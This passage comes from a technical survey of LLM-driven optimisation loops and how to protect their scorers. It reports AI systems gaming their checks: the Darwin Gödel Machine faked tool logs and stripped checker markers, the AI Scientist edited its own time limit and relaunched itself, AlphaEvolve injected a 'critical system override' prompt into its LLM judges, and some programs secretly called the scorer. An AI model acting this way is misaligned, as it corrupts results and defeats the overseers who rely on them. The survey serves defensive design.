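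The warning can also do damage. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The warning relies on the gap between reward and success, so it is unreliable when success is measured poorly. Simulated running tasks have no success criterion, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while rewards were around 2,000. The warning went off in every round, and the model kept deleting useful parts of the reward.

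Newer models and fuller prompts make first drafts better. In a later comparison, every model got a complete description of the interface and the list of common mistakes. On KeyCorridor, Claude Opus 5's first drafts averaged 84.2% and its refined rewards 99.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average rose from 62.7% to 77.9% after refinement, while Haiku's fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. Across two tasks, none of the six differences between drafts and refined rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek's 62.7% average had a standard deviation of 40 points, so using one of its first drafts untested would be risky.

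A fixed fitness function can also be exploited. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports running Eureka with GPT-5 on a task where a humanoid robot should walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The benchmark's success check tests only whether the robot reached the task's end state, not how it got there. Eureka found rewards that taught the robot to throw or kick the package to the target. In the terms used here, this is an exploit of F, and preventing the model from changing F did not stop it.

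Their own system, RDA, selects reward functions with a vision-language model, which can interpret video, instead of a success check. It splits the instruction into subtasks, scores recordings of the robot on each one, and keeps the reward function with the highest average. In one round, the robot pushed the package with its torso. The model detected the weak contact between the hands and the package, and rewrote the reward function so that forward progress earned reward only while both hands touched the package.

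On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instructions and Eureka's scored 0.47. RDA's success rate, 0.42, was slightly lower than Eureka's. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction scores and RDA selects with GPT-5, so any flaw that both models miss would inflate RDA's score. The benchmark's own success check is better evidence because RDA does not select on it. On the two tasks that Lee and colleagues studied most closely, the package and a charger that a robot arm must plug in, RDA succeeded every time and Eureka half the time.

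RDA gives its model more control than Eureka does, because the model also rewrites the subtask descriptions that it grades against. In the package example, the new wording was stricter, requiring continuous contact with both hands. But only the original instruction is fixed, and no outside check would stop the model from loosening the wording. RDA also returns the highest-scoring reward from any round, even though scores from different rounds may be based on different wordings.

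### When there is no separate fitness function

For some tasks nobody has a fitness function, and writing one can be as hard as writing the reward. Ma and colleagues faced this problem in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where they wanted agents that drive fast and follow the rules of motorsport. Their system has a language model write reward functions and trains an agent on each of the more promising ones. A vision-language model then compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking. A person watches only the top-ranked agent and writes comments for the next round.

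Training a production agent takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, and even the shortened training used during the search takes a fifth as many epochs. The system therefore filters reward functions before training, scoring each one against stored comparisons from earlier rounds. The score is (2P − D)/D, where D is the number of comparisons and P is the number that the reward function matches. Matching 8 out of 10 gives 0.6, and a random reward function would average 0. The stored comparisons come from the vision-language model, so the filter repeats that model's errors. The only outside judgement was written feedback from one of the researchers. With this feedback, the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined over a long time. The experiments used one car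 on one track.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also remove the human. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes a description of the robot and the task, and a language model writes the metrics used to choose among reward functions. The system creates three of these evaluators at the start, keeps them fixed, and picks each round's winner by their vote. To isolate the effect of letting the model write the metrics, they also ran a version of LEARN-Opt with human-written ones. Both versions used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, and ran ten times per task.

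On two tasks, the average run beat the simulator's default reward only when people had written the metric. A four-legged robot reached an average speed of 6.27 with model-written metrics (standard deviation 2.40) and 8.12 with human-written ones (standard deviation 0.42), while the default reward gave 7.04. For a quadcopter that had to hover at a given point, the average distance from the point was 0.64 with model-written metrics, 0.35 with human-written ones and 0.42 with the default reward. The differences were small for a humanoid and for an arm opening a cabinet.

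The model's metrics look much better in the best of the ten runs, with a speed of 8.33 against 8.77 for human metrics and a distance of 0.29 against 0.26. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the system several times and take the best result. But they used the human-written metrics to identify the best result, and LEARN-Opt users aren't supposed to need those. Someone without such metrics would have to pick a run another way, and would probably end up closer to the average.

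A few examples of good behaviour can partly replace a fitness function. *Code as Reward* (2024) describes a system in which a vision-language model writes reward programs and an automatic verifier tests them on a handful of expert recordings and some random ones. A sensible reward should favour the experts. A test like this might have caught the reward of 0.02 per step, because an agent that wanders at random for a long time can collect more of it than an expert who walks straight to the goal. The test needs no training run and no formula for success, but it can't reveal loopholes that neither the experts nor the random agents used.

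### SAGA: objectives that change during the search

SAGA, which Du and colleagues presented in December 2025 and later revised, lets a model change what the search is for. The user describes a goal in plain language, such as new antibiotics that are potent, safe and possible to synthesize, and can add some initial objectives. Four modules then take turns:

- The planner proposes measurable objectives, says whether to maximize or minimize each one, and can assign weights.
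- The implementer turns each objective into a scoring function. It looks for suitable methods and software on the web, writes the code and tests it in an isolated environment. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, it sends the objective back to the planner.
- The optimizer searches for candidates with high scores, usually by having a language model modify and recombine the best ones so far.
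- The analyzer studies the trends in the scores and the winning candidates themselves, then reports what the planner should change. It can also end the search if it judges that the candidates meet the goal.

SAGA has three levels of human involvement. In co-pilot mode, scientists can revise both the planner's objectives and the analyzer's reports. In semi-pilot mode they comment only on the reports, and in autopilot mode they do neither. The implementer runs without human input in all three modes, so a scientist can approve "metabolic stability" as an objective without reading the code that measures it.

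In autopilot mode, people supplied the goal and the initial objectives. Du and colleagues also hid a set of evaluation metrics from SAGA while it ran, but these metrics only measured the final results and didn't affect which objectives SAGA adopted. Eureka, by contrast, uses its fitness function to select a reward function in every round. SAGA doesn't adopt an objective merely because it raises scores, which avoids the most direct way of weakening the scorer, but its own models still judge whether a new objective is an improvement.

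The antibiotic search shows what this judgement can contribute. In autopilot mode, the analyzer found that molecules with higher predicted activity tended to look less like usable drugs, and that many top candidates contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner responded with a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug likeness. Experts later examined the stability score and found it correct. SAGA-Opt, the same optimizer without the other three modules, kept its initial objectives and over-optimized predicted activity, and its molecules had significantly lower drug likeness on average. SAGA's objectives also helped an older molecule generator, REINVENT4, so the benefit doesn't depend on SAGA's own optimizer.

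Every metric in the comparison with SAGA-Opt, including drug likeness, is a score computed from a molecule's properties. SAGA had also added its own drug-likeness filter, so it was partly optimizing for a metric similar to the hidden one. The result is good evidence that the planner found an objective missing from the initial list, but it doesn't show whether the molecules would work better in a patient, or even in a test tube.

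Du and colleagues then had SAGA's top 28 compounds synthesized and tested them on *E. coli*. Four of them inhibited bacterial growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre, in combination with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane more permeable. One of the four also showed minimal toxicity in two human cell lines at that same concentration, which was the lowest that stopped the bacteria. The researchers write that the compound's potency and ability to enter the bacteria need work, and they present it as a first hit, the starting point of drug development.

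They also used SAGA to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Three of the 24 designs tested in the laboratory bound to PD-L1. The combined score that SAGA developed separated these three from the other 21 (p = 0.03), while none of the individual metrics reached significance. This tests a model-written scorer against an outside measurement, but it is based on only three binders.

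| SAGA result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Molecules more drug-like than SAGA-Opt's | Computed |
| Four of 28 compounds inhibit *E. coli* by over 80% with the permeability aid | Laboratory |
| One of the four has minimal toxicity in human cell lines | Laboratory |
| Nanobody designs match or exceed those of two specialized tools on most metrics | Computed |
| Three of 24 nanobodies bind PD-L1 | Laboratory |
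| SAGA's combined score separates binders from non-binders | Computed score against laboratory results |
| Better DNA sequences, magnets, hard materials and chemical plants | Computed |

SAGA can find real hits: four of the 28 compounds tested in the laboratory were active. These results don't show whether changing the objectives helped, because the reported tests include no compounds from SAGA-Opt, which uses a fixed scorer.

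The evidence on human involvement is also computational. On hard materials, autopilot mode scored about as well as the modes with human help on all five metrics. The plant designs varied more when humans were less involved, because they depended strongly on the objectives' weights. Du and colleagues write that SAGA relies on objectives a computer can evaluate, and that other problems would require feedback from experts or an automated laboratory during the search.

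### A decision procedure

These systems suggest four steps for deciding how much of a scorer to delegate to a model. The steps use rough calculations, but these are often enough to make the decision.

1. Try to write a check that rejects everything an expert would reject. If this works, as it does for circle packing, keep the check fixed and let the model write only the parts beneath it, such as Eureka's rewards. If the check covers the result but not how the system achieves it, as with the thrown package, have someone watch the winners and extend the check. The case for letting a model revise the scorer is strongest when experts keep rejecting top candidates for reasons that nobody had listed beforehand. Even then, a person may be able to make the revisions if they are few.

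2. Work out what one trusted check costs in money and time. It may take seconds, as with a proposed solution to the logic problem 3-SAT, on which researchers have also compared fixed and evolving scorers. It may instead require ten days of training or the synthesis of a new compound. Before settling for an expensive check, look for a cheaper one that catches some of the same errors, such as a few expert recordings or measurements from earlier projects. If the loop can afford a check in every round, let the check decide which version of the scorer to keep.

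3. Count how many checks the project can afford, and compare this with the number that the decision needs. Finding a hit takes far fewer than comparing two scorers. If one candidate in seven is active, as in SAGA's *E. coli* test, 15 tests give a 90% chance of finding at least one. But suppose a builder wants to know whether a new scorer has doubled the hit rate from one in 14 to one in seven. At the usual standards, 5% significance and 80% power, that takes about 290 compounds from each scorer. A project that can afford 28 should save them for the final candidates and select scorers on existing measurements, if it has any. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose tests include reward design, selects its evaluators on labels in this way. With neither new nor existing measurements to select on, a person should approve each revision and read the scoring code as well as the name of the objective.

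4. Estimate what a false success would cost. Suppose that one winner in ten is an exploit and that acting on one would waste $200,000. Skipping the final check then costs $20,000 per winner on average, so a $5,000 check pays for itself if it catches at least a quarter of the exploits. Delegation is easiest to justify when false successes are cheap, for example when the loop only draws up a shortlist that a laboratory will test anyway. SAGA's antibiotic search was of this kind, and a bad candidate there cost one synthesis and one assay. If people will act on the winner without testing it, because a test is impossible or comes too late, they should write the scorer themselves and freeze it for the whole search. They can still ask a model to suggest objectives they may have missed.

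## Limiting what the loop can edit and what the scorer reads

Two of the four kinds of separation, write access and information, are permissions governing who may change each part of the loop and who may read it.

The Infinity Machine, a research agent from October 2026, can edit anything it has a legitimate reason to change, such as its prompts and tools (Ganesan, 2026). It cannot write to the kernel, which holds everything that would let it change its own grade, including the scorers, the hidden test data and the budget. The table applies this rule to the parts of a typical loop and adds who may read each part.

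| Part | Who may read it | Who may write it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate code | Solver, scorer, reviewers | Solver | The search works by changing it. An AI judge may need a copy without the comments. |
| Scorer code | People, and any model that proposes revisions | People, or an approval step outside the loop | A solver that reads it can aim at its gaps. A solver that writes it can set its own score. |
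| Test data | Scorer | People | The solver needs practice examples, but a candidate that knows the test answers can just store them. |
| Time limits | Everyone | People | The solver has to plan its runs, and scores are comparable only if every candidate has the same limit. |
| Logs | Everyone, apart from any hidden scores | Controller | A candidate that writes its own log can leave things out or make them up. |
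| Final report | Everyone | A model may write the text, but the controller supplies the scores | Readers need to trace each number to a record that the solver could not edit. |

Some tasks don't need all the reading limits. In circle packing, the scorer's rules are the problem statement, so hiding the scorer's code would conceal little from the solver. On problems like this, the Infinity Machine gives its agents a verifier to test their work. The kernel then runs the verifier again in its own sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, and only the kernel's result counts.

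### Two systems that could edit too much

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system of the same name that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Such an edit can only work if the limit is in code that the system can edit. If it works, it changes the test, because a method that ran for two hours is not comparable with one that had to stop after one.

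The same lack of limits caused problems unrelated to scores in other runs. In one, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and processes multiplied until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of its model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The paper recommends running the system in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, with restricted internet access and a cap on storage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the AI Scientist, still describes the system's direct sandboxing as minimal. It repeats the advice more strongly and adds a limit on processes, but whoever runs the system still has to set these limits.

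A system can let the solver adjust its time limit up to a maximum that the solver cannot change. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out studies with human participants. The coding agent sets its own timeout, since some statistical models take long to fit, but it cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. The Infinity Machine similarly limits spending. Its kernel checks an agent's spending before each model call and stops the agent at a cap, which is $4 by default.

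The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own code. The loop tests each new version on programming tasks, keeps the working versions in an archive, and picks parents for further versions from that archive. The agent cannot change the rules for the archive or for choosing parents.

The researchers noticed that the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up its tool use when its input was very long. In one log, it wrote a test command and output showing six passing tests, all as ordinary text, without running anything. The benchmark has its own tests, so a false log could not raise the score directly, but an agent that relies on such a log may stop looking for bugs.

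Zhang, Hu and colleagues then asked the DGM to fix this flaw. They had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. A checker looked for these markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. Each version of the agent worked on three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for avoiding imitated calls and, if it earned that point, a second for using real tools throughout. The final score was the average across the tasks, so a perfect score was 2.0.

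In a run of 150 iterations, one version scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting tool output from the text when no tool had run. Another version scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, despite instructions not to change them. The checker no longer had any markers to find, but the model still invented tool calls.

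Removing the markers was tampering, because they were part of the checker's input. The agent could remove them without bypassing any restriction, since the code that wrote them was part of the code it was supposed to improve. The score didn't reveal the tampering, but the record of code changes shows the exact edit that removed the markers.

The researchers had already hidden the checker's code from the agent while it modified itself, because they saw this kind of cheating more often when the agent could read the code. Hiding it seems to help, although they give no rates, and it did not stop the version that removed the markers. They suggest future work on a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Builders can already keep logging outside the agent's control. The Infinity Machine's kernel records tool calls itself and never relies on an agent's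 report of what it ran.

### EurekAgent's protected environment

EurekAgent is a system for research problems with a measurable score. It runs existing coding agents and leaves the choice of method to them. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, concentrate instead on the environment in which the agents work. The agents get a command line, web search and the results of earlier rounds, within these limits:

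- Each run takes place in a container, so agents cannot change files elsewhere on the machine.
- The evaluator and any test data stay outside the agents' workspace. An agent submits a candidate to a grading service and gets a score back, but it cannot read or change the evaluator.
- The system writes the official result files, and software hooks block agents from modifying them.
- Agents that work in parallel cannot see each other's work until the next round. This doesn't protect the scorer, but it stops them from all settling on one approach too early.
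- Users set the time limits, for example 20 minutes to propose ideas for the circle problem and 120 minutes to carry them out. Agents can ask how much time remains, and they get a warning if the deadline is close and required files are missing.
- Users also set a cost limit, which ends the run. Agents don't see how much they have spent.

The evidence for this design is EurekAgent's performance on its tasks, which shows that agents can do strong work within these limits. EurekAgent improved on the best published results for three mathematical problems, including circle packing. It also wrote a GPU program that ran about 4.3% faster than the best competition entry the researchers retested, and it earned medals in six of seven machine-learning competitions.

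The results don't show how much tampering the limits prevented, because Xin and colleagues did not run the same agents without the limits or count blocked attempts. Counting them would be easy, since a hook that blocks a forbidden write can also record it. Running the agents without the limits would show how often they tamper when they can.

Locking the evaluator also locks in its tolerance for small errors, which could explain the gain in the circle-packing result. EurekAgent's packing has a sum of radii of 2.635999, which is 0.000013 more than the previous best AI result of 2.635986. The evaluator tolerates errors of up to 0.000001 in its boundary and overlap tests, so in a packing where neighbouring circles just touch, the solver could add 0.0000005 to every radius and still pass. Over 26 circles, that adds exactly 0.000013 to the sum. The previous result had the same tolerance, so the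 comparison is fair by the evaluator's rules, but a gain this small could come from using more of the tolerance rather than from a better arrangement. Settling the question would require scoring both packings with exact arithmetic.

Ganesan found that agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration, even though the agents could not write to the scorers. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for them.

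### Hiding text that the scorer does not need

A scorer that reads text can treat the text's claims as true. This happened in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. The goal is to fill an archive with puzzles that require different combinations of ten skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. One language model writes a puzzle for a target combination, and a second model labels the skills it requires. This label determines the puzzle's place in the archive.

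*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, describes a failure in an ACES experiment that started from only three puzzles. The model that wrote new puzzles put a comment at the top of its code listing difficult skills, but the code was simple and used none of them. The labelling model copied the skills from the comment. The archive filled up and seemed to hold a great variety of puzzles, although most of the variety was in the labels. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments from the code before showing it to the labelling model.

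The original paper, *ACES* (2023), gives a slightly different account. It reports the behaviour, which it calls label hacking, in preliminary experiments, where the false claims appeared in a description that the generator wrote along with the puzzle. The remedy was to have the model describe each puzzle separately, without any mention of the target skills. In both versions, the judge no longer reads a statement by the generator it is judging. *ACES* claims only that this mitigates the problem, and a generator could still mislead a judge with function names or code that never runs.

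Hiding text from the scorer does not help when the scorer has to read the misleading part. Dharna and colleagues describe this problem in Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search maximized this number. Some of the prompts it found were so unusual that the classifier labeled safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with useless prompts. Since the answers could not be hidden, the researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

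### Programs that consult the scorer

Candidates can also raise their scores by reading the scorer while it runs them. In the CloudCast task, the solver writes an algorithm for sending data between cloud providers cheaply, and the score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) used the task to compare discovery loops. Some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for the scorer's functions at run time and tried to use this off-limits access to score several options in secret and return the best one.

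A circle-packing program also scores its own attempts, which is fine because its output is a packing that anyone can check. In CloudCast, however, the product is the algorithm, which has to work for customers who have no scorer.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found these programs by reading the code. Genuine programs seemed unable to score above about 0.01 (a cost of $99), while the cheating ones typically exceeded 0.015 (a cost below about $66), so the researchers discarded every CloudCast result above 0.015. This cutoff is easy to apply, but it misses cheating programs that score lower and would also remove a genuine program that scored higher. It is also applied only after the search, so it can't stop a cheating program from becoming the parent of later ones.

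Running the candidate and the scorer in separate processes also helps, because it prevents tampering through shared memory. The candidate receives the network data and returns a plan, and the scorer computes the plan's cost in its own process. The candidate can still estimate costs from the data it received, as any legitimate algorithm would.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop called Vesper that checks for cheating during the search. After a candidate passes the evaluation, a separate agent session reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper excludes flagged candidates from the pool of parents, so later candidates don't inherit their exploits. But the loop also ends up optimizing against the reviewing agent, as with the tampering detector in the decoupled-approval experiments, so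 exploits the agent misses will survive.

### CoEvoSkills: a verifier that doesn't see how the work was done

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits the information available to a scorer that changes during the search. It produces skills for AI agents, meaning packages of instructions and scripts for a type of task. It uses one language model in two separate sessions, one as a generator that writes the skill and the other as a verifier that writes tests for the results.

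The verifier sees the task, the input data, the output files and its own earlier tests. It does not see the generator's reasoning or the skill's source code, so the generator's explanations cannot persuade it. A third component, a hidden set of correct tests, is the trusted check. The loop works like this:

1. The generator writes a skill and uses it to produce output.
2. The verifier writes tests and applies them. If any fail, it explains the likely cause, and the generator revises the skill while the tests stay fixed.
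3. Once all the verifier's tests pass, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the hidden tests. It tells the generator only whether the skill passed.
4. If the skill failed, the verifier writes stricter tests, still without seeing the hidden ones, and the loop continues.

The loop can consult the hidden tests at most five times per task, which limits how much the generator can learn about them. EurekAgent's grading service, by comparison, returns a score for every submission. The Infinity Machine never shows its agents the private scores.

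The table gives the percentage of 85 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in each setting.

| Setting | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| CoEvoSkills | 71.1 |
| Skills written by people | 53.5 |
| Background documents, no skill | 42.4 |
| CoEvoSkills without the verifier | 41.1 |
| No skill or documents | 30.6 |

The comparison with human-written skills gives CoEvoSkills an advantage, because its loop had already received verdicts from the hidden tests that determine the final pass rate. But those verdicts cannot explain the whole gain, because the version without the verifier also received them and did no better than an agent with only the background documents. Each of these two figures comes from a single run, although a gap of about 30 points is probably too large to be chance.

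The verifier's feedback therefore seems to help a lot. The experiments don't show how much of that help comes from isolating the verifier, because they don't include one that can read the generator's reasoning and code. ACES gives a reason to expect isolation to help somewhat, but it used a different kind of judge on a different task.

### What the limits cost

A verifier given less information can also make mistakes that a better-informed one might avoid. In one CoEvoSkills task, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness, correct to five decimal places. The verifier estimated the period itself and at first accepted any answer within 1% of its estimate. A skill passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but failed one of the four hidden tests because its answer wasn't precise enough.

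Later the generator switched to a more realistic model of how a planet dims its star, and got a period of 3.24156 days. The verifier still used a cruder method and got 3.24158, so it marked the better answer as wrong. Reading the source code would have shown the verifier that the skill used a more accurate method, but it would also have exposed the verifier to whatever the generator wrote there to justify its work. The hidden tests showed which answer was right in this case, but a project without a trusted check would have had no way to tell.

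The CloudCast programs suggest that someone should read the code, because a plan's cost alone does not show how the program found it. One compromise is to separate scoring from reviewing. The scorer sees only the outputs, or code without comments. The reviewer sees everything but can only reject candidates, so persuading the reviewer cannot raise a candidate's score. Vesper's reviewing agent works roughly like this.

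Locking the scorer also prevents the loop from repairing it. In one of the Infinity Machine's fully autonomous runs, an agent wrote the scorer before the search and got the direction of the score wrong. The system's automatic checks tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked solutions in the right order, and the search ran to the end with the reversed score. In the human-supervised runs, two scorers were exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them.

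A solver can help with repairs without write access if it has a way to report problems. EurekAgent begins each run with a session that tries out the grading service and can pause to ask a person for help if the setup is unclear or broken. This session is more likely to catch a scorer that crashes than one that is too lenient, because a lenient scorer seems to work. But the solver may know about the leniency. In two of the four cases in which the Infinity Machine's agents gamed a scorer, they disclosed it, once in a notebook and once when asked what a reviewer should worry about. Asking every solver that question after each run takes little effort. The answer can go to whoever is allowed to change the scorer, but it should never count as proof that the scorer is sound.

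## Testing a scorer for loopholes before the search

A loop can repair some of its scorer's flaws during the search, as *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* does, but by then many candidates may already descend from ones that exploited those flaws. Looking for flaws before the search takes fewer resources, and the methods are the same whether a person or a model wrote the scorer.

Georgiev and colleagues describe such flaws in detail. They ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and it found loopholes in several of the scorers, even though mathematicians had written them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

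### How AlphaEvolve got round the mathematicians' scorers

Many of the problems are about functions or shapes, which a computer can usually examine at only finitely many points. One problem asks for a function f that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1. The score is the smallest value of ∫f(x)f(x+t)dx over all shifts t from 0 to 1, divided by the square of ∫|f(x)|dx. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. The scorer estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve, which could propose any function, always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score. For example, a function with tall, narrow spikes can look much larger than it is if the spikes fall on the points the scorer samples.

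This was the first problem the researchers tried. They write that they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width, and would limit their height. The overlap of a step function with its shifted copy changes linearly between shifts by whole steps. If the step width divides 1 evenly, the smallest overlap therefore occurs at one of finitely many shifts, and the scorer can compute it exactly by adding products. The researchers don't report trying this problem again, but the same restriction worked on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the best known bounds.

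The researchers noticed another flaw because they already knew the right answer. The problem asks how few triangles a network can contain if a given fraction of all possible links is present. The solution is a known curve, and they were testing whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks at a time. The scorer plotted each as a point, with its share of possible links on one axis and its share of possible triangles on the other. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize. The area soon fell below that under the true curve, which should have been impossible.

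The straight lines caused the error. A network with half of all possible links can be triangle-free, and one with two thirds of them must have at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway between these two points, at 7/12 of all links, the straight line gives 11.1% of possible triangles, but the true minimum is 11.9%. The curve of true minimums bulges above the line, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

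The repaired scorer draws a horizontal line to the left of each point, because removing links never adds triangles, and a line with slope 3 to the right, because the minimum share of triangles can't rise faster than that. It then measures the area below all of these lines, which is never smaller than the true area. With only the two networks above, this scorer would give 22.2% at the halfway point, which is much too high. But its errors can only worsen a candidate's score, so AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by finding more suitable networks, and it converged on the correct curve.

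Loosely stated constraints cause a different kind of exploit. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at equal distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, uses this problem in a 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*, to show how AlphaEvolve exploited degenerate solutions and forgiving tolerances. The first scorer treated distances as equal if they differed by no more than a small tolerance. Points that almost coincide pass this test because their distances to any other point are almost the same.

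The later scorer fixes the polygon's diameter at 1 and divides each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so halving that side quadruples the penalty. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it. Mathematicians already knew that such polygons exist. It found none in which every vertex has four.

For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe precautions rather than exploits:

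| Problem | Weak point | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on how densely spheres can pack | Rounding errors | Extended precision and exact fractions |
| Seven cylinders that all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders, where small numerical errors matter most | Every contact must lie inside a cube with side 100 |
| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | Rounded numbers can't show whether a point lies exactly on a line | Points with whole-number coordinates, lines with rational slopes and intercepts |
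| Points that form no convex polygon with k corners | Points that nearly coincide or nearly lie on one line | A score of minus infinity for such layouts |
| The largest solid that fits round two corners of a corridor | Errors that build up in standard geometry software | Count only cells that provably stay inside the corridor |

These precautions have drawbacks. Some arrangements of points and lines cannot exist on a whole-number grid, so the search can no longer find them. Computing with exact fractions is slow, and for a problem related to sphere packing the researchers compared a fast but exploitable scorer with a slower, exact one. In the corridor problem, however, the cautious method guarantees a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's solid, only slightly below the researchers' best estimate of 1.84. The better of two earlier designs has an estimated volume of 1.77, so even the guaranteed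 figure is an improvement.

Candidates can also mislead a scorer that relies on language models, as the false comments in ACES did. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to evolve a program for a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the program may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

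AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve tried simpler wording, then turned to prompt injection, text designed to override a model's instructions. One question announced a critical system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. It earned the full $110 without solving the puzzle.

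In a similar game, programs had to identify a hidden function by asking a cheap language model about it, and they learned to phrase questions so that the model's replies revealed the formula. The researchers then counted every reply other than "no" as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model still got many of the harder questions wrong.

An exact scorer can also test too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a method that works on an n × n grid for every n, but scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but its results for other values of n were inconsistent.

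### Programs that pass the tests and break something else

Research on computer systems seems well suited to discovery loops because speed and cost are easy to measure. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, point out that correctness is often easy to check too, for instance by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. They tested three discovery loops on ten such problems. They warn that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators" and recommend robust checks and varied tests.

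The search loop ShinkaEvolve breeds new programs only from correct ones, while OpenEvolve, another loop, does not have this restriction. But a correctness check can only enforce rules that somebody has defined. If nobody sets a memory limit, a program can pass the check and run faster by using far more memory than the real system has. Allowing only small edits may also help, because a full rewrite can drop safeguards that a small edit would leave in place.

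Checking correctness is harder when a loop can change an entire system. In *SEIS*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents speed up an inference engine, the software that runs a trained language model. The agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in sessions of up to two hours, and the main experiments took 480 sessions. Each session built on the most recent version that had passed the tests. The best engine produced text 3.27 times as fast as the original, with about the same accuracy on two tasks.

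The agents could not change the scorer, because it ran outside their process and the system restored protected files before scoring. Even so, the researchers found four kinds of failure in engines that had passed the tests in use at the time.

The first quality test used multiple-choice questions and compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers. An engine computes these in a single pass over the question, so the test never ran the code that writes an answer piece by piece. One engine matched the original's probabilities on every question but did worse on mathematics problems that required a written answer, so the researchers switched to tests with written answers.

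The speed test also had a loophole, because it ignored the marker that ends a model's answer in order to make every answer the same length. One engine had removed this marker from the model's possible outputs and still passed, but in normal use it kept writing until it reached the length limit. Another engine crashed as soon as the marker was switched on. Xu and colleagues added short requests that had to end normally, and this check later rejected 14 sessions in the main experiments.

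A third failure appeared only when requests varied. One engine cached information about a request and sometimes reused it for the next request, where it was out of date. This could make the engine hang on a series of different requests, but the speed test missed the problem because it repeated the same prompt. The researchers added varied requests to the test that agents could run themselves. In a later run, an agent hit the same problem and fixed it.

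The remaining failure got past all of these improved tests. At each step, a language model computes a value for every item in its vocabulary, and an engine can save time by leaving some out. One engine omitted about 39% of the vocabulary but lost only 1.36 percentage points of accuracy on the mathematics test compared with the original. The missing items hardly mattered because the test questions were in English and the answers were numbers. Xu and colleagues discovered the omission by reading the code. Nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's 12 final engines omitted part of the vocabulary, and a tenth engine skipped part of the model's computation for certain input lengths.

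Some of these failures may have been ordinary bugs. The loop keeps a fast engine whether the flaw is a mistake or a deliberate shortcut, so a builder should test for both.

Testing the engines on inputs that the agents had not used for development exposed further problems. One engine ran 2.39 times as fast as the original on the development inputs but only 0.77 times as fast on others, because it had no fast path for longer texts. Two engines stayed within three points of the original on the mathematics test but lost almost 30 points on a test that required finding a fact in a longer text. Before the search, a builder can set aside inputs that differ in length and come from a different kind of task.

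### Specifications as scorers

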